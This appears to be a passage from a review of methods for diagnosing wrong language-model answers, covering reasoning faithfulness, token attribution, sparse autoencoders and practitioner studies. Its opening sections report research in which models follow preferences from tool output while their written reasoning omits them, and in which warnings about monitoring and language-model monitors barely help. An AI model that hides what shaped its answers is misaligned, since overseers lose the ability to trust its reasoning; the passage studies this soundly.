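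Gema and colleagues measured how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, counting only answers that followed it. On every model, such decisions appeared less often when the preference came from a tool than from the user, and less often when it came from raw material than from a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer's note in the loan example is raw material from a retrieval tool, the combination for which such decisions appeared least often on all 15 models.

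The researchers also calculated how often an answer follows the preference without the reasoning saying so:

undisclosed = share of answers that follow × (1 − share of those that disclose)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning discloses this in 80% of those cases, then 10% of all answers follow the preference without disclosing it. If the disclosure rate falls to 30%, that share rises to 35%.

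These results don't prove that the preference caused each answer. Each preference had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers followed it in every condition, so some may have matched it by chance. If preferences from tools influence fewer answers, the reasoning would mention them less often even if it left out nothing relevant. The scenarios also concerned opinion and style, whereas the loan question has a correct answer.

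Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap on seven of the 15, in some cases only because more cases went undisclosed when the preference was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. Gema and colleagues then had two other language models look for adopted preferences in the transcripts. Access to the reasoning detectably helped one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message.

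### When the reasoning omits a hint but still matters

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything a large network computes, but what it does describe may be accurate.

Researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed it. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In a second test, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether the answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that affected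 the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 reasoning texts per question and calculated the chance that a sample of k contains at least one that mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts that led to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n. For a hint presented as a professor's opinion, the chance was nearly 0.9 for one model with k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more texts made little difference.

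The figure can be high even when few texts mention the hint, because the chance of finding at least one that does rises with the number of texts sampled. If 8 of 128 texts mention the hint, a sample of 16 will include at least one of them 67% of the time, but a developer who reads only one text has a 6% chance of seeing a mention. It therefore helps to generate the reasoning several times and read every version. A document that appears in any version is worth removing to test whether it caused the output, though a document that appears in none may still be the cause.

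### Scoring the words behind an answer

Token attribution can narrow the search for the text that influenced an answer from a document to a sentence. The developer must first choose which part of the answer to explain. In "No fee applies", the first word determines the meaning, so a useful score to explain is the log-probability of "No" minus that of "A", which would begin "A 1% fee applies." Explaining the whole answer would also include the input's influence on "fee" and "applies", which are likely once the model has written "No".

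Beekman built a diagnostic toolkit that offers three attribution methods: SHAP, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. In this toolkit, all three need access to the model's internals. AttnLRP computes its scores with one backward pass per output token, so it doesn't need to run the model on thousands of altered prompts. Attention maps take even less computation but cover only one step of the model's calculation.

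Suppose an attribution method highlights a sentence in the 2023 terms. The developer can delete that sentence and see whether the probability of "No" falls, say from 0.80 to 0.15, then restore it and delete another sentence of the same length for comparison. If the probability is still 0.79 after the second deletion, the first sentence matters to the answer. This test works with any attribution method, and a developer with a short prompt could skip attribution and delete each sentence in turn.

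Attribution is harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the model has already written "so early repayment is free", the word "No" in its answer follows mainly from that phrase, and the attribution may assign little weight to the retrieved documents. The developer then has to explain the phrase in the reasoning instead of the answer.

### Looking for concepts inside the model

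Sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, are small networks that split a model's internal activity into candidate concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of the method.

At a given layer, the language model represents a token as a list of numbers h. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original as

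ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction for one feature, z gives the strength of each feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label the features, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate them.

The developer needs the model's weights and an autoencoder trained for the right layer, so this method doesn't work on models available only through a paid interface. Public collections provide trained autoencoders for some open models. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2, with up to about a million features per layer, and Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama 3.1. The website Neuronpedia provides labels for many of the Gemma features.

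In the loan case, the developer might find a feature labelled "absence of charges" that is active while the model processes the customer's note. To test whether it affects the answer, the developer switches the feature off and runs the rest of the model. The autoencoder's copy is never perfect, so the edit should change only the feature's own contribution:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the list with the feature set to zero. Suppose h is (3, 1), the copy is (2.8, 0.7) and the feature contributes (2, 0). The correct edit gives (1, 1). Passing on the edited copy instead gives (0.8, 0.7), so a change in the answer might come partly from the copying error.

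Even if a clean edit to a feature changes the answer, that does not prove the model normally uses the feature in this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that worked by activating a previously dormant route to the output. Switching off a feature the model does use may also change nothing if another part of the model does the same job, as with attention heads.

A circuit is a broader explanation that consists of a set of features and the connections through which they produce an answer. Researchers have to test the connections as well as the features to support it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a version of the randomisation test. In several settings, features from language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

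### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was steering, which means changing the model's internal activity so that its answer includes the concept.

The simplest competing method was the difference in means. It takes the model's average activation for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The resulting direction can be used for both tasks.

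| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from their own list of labels. The labels were part of the problem, since detection improved greatly when the researchers instead used 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the feature. But counting words worked almost as well as the better-chosen features, which suggests the detection task was fairly easy. Integrated gradients did poorly at finding a concept in a text, which is only indirect evidence of how well it explains an answer.

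Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the steering result. They labelled features by matching them to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute, but still worse than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches among features that looked promising for steering, so a developer who needs one particular concept may not do as well. For most of the forums, the experiment ran within a day on one server.

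Detection matters more than steering for debugging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 113 datasets. They tested whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to five ordinary kinds would help. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probes did best in validation on 14 datasets, but average accuracy on the test data fell slightly. Adding them also brought no overall gain when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

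Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the autoencoders on two common development tasks, finding spurious cues and faulty data. The first results looked promising, but simple methods then worked about as well.

In these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong can't collect examples of it, but might get an idea of the fault from a ready-made list of features. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider this kind of exploration a remaining use for sparse autoencoders. Testing whether the features help developers find faults sooner would require an experiment in which the developers don't know the faults in advance.

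### Who uses these methods

Most documented use of sparse autoencoders comes from specialists. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few successes. In one, a team used circuits of features to find and remove bias in a classifier. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites a report in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes putting such methods into production with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. But it also cites another report, in which a research team says it is giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

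Research interest in a method is a poor guide to how widely people use it. Concept-based methods were the most common in the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, but most of the people they surveyed had used feature attribution.

Beekman's study gives the closest view of developers working on language models. Between October 2025 and February 2026, eight practitioners, including three machine-learning engineers, spent about half an hour each diagnosing a model that summarised or simplified scientific papers. They had a toolkit of 13 methods, which they could run from a web page without installing anything.

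Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run before they changed any settings or tried deeper methods. Six said they compared runs, for example with different prompts, to work out what affected the output. One engineer said, "A lot of times it is me changing something and running it again." Another participant used SHAP, an attribution method, after looking at the data and the outputs, and said it "helped me get the confirmation that the model was not really working well". SHAP played a modest role here, since it confirmed a problem without identifying the cause.

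Six participants needed outside help to understand a method or metric, such as looking up a definition or asking a language model. Removing the installation work had made implementation easier, but participants still didn't know what to do with the results. Nobody got past the early stages of a diagnosis, possibly because the sessions were short and the software was unfinished. Beekman both built the toolkit and analysed the interviews, and found the participants through the supervisors' contacts.

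There is even less evidence about people who build applications on top of existing models. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews, conducted in Korean, with five practitioners about how their teams find and diagnose failures in products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. It proposes expanding a set of test cases while refining the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) notes that most research on language-model development relies on people's recollections or on aggregated data, so little is known about how teams interpret a model's behaviour from day to day.

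None of these studies counts how many application developers read the written reasoning, compute token attributions or look at internal features when an answer is wrong. Dhaini and colleagues' figures for SHAP and LIME don't provide that count, because they mostly concern classifiers. Logs from tracing platforms could show how often developers open the reasoning after a failure and what they change next, but not whether the reasoning led them to the right cause. Researchers would have to test that with the kind of comparison Davis and colleagues recommend, using application developers and a document question-answering system with known faults.
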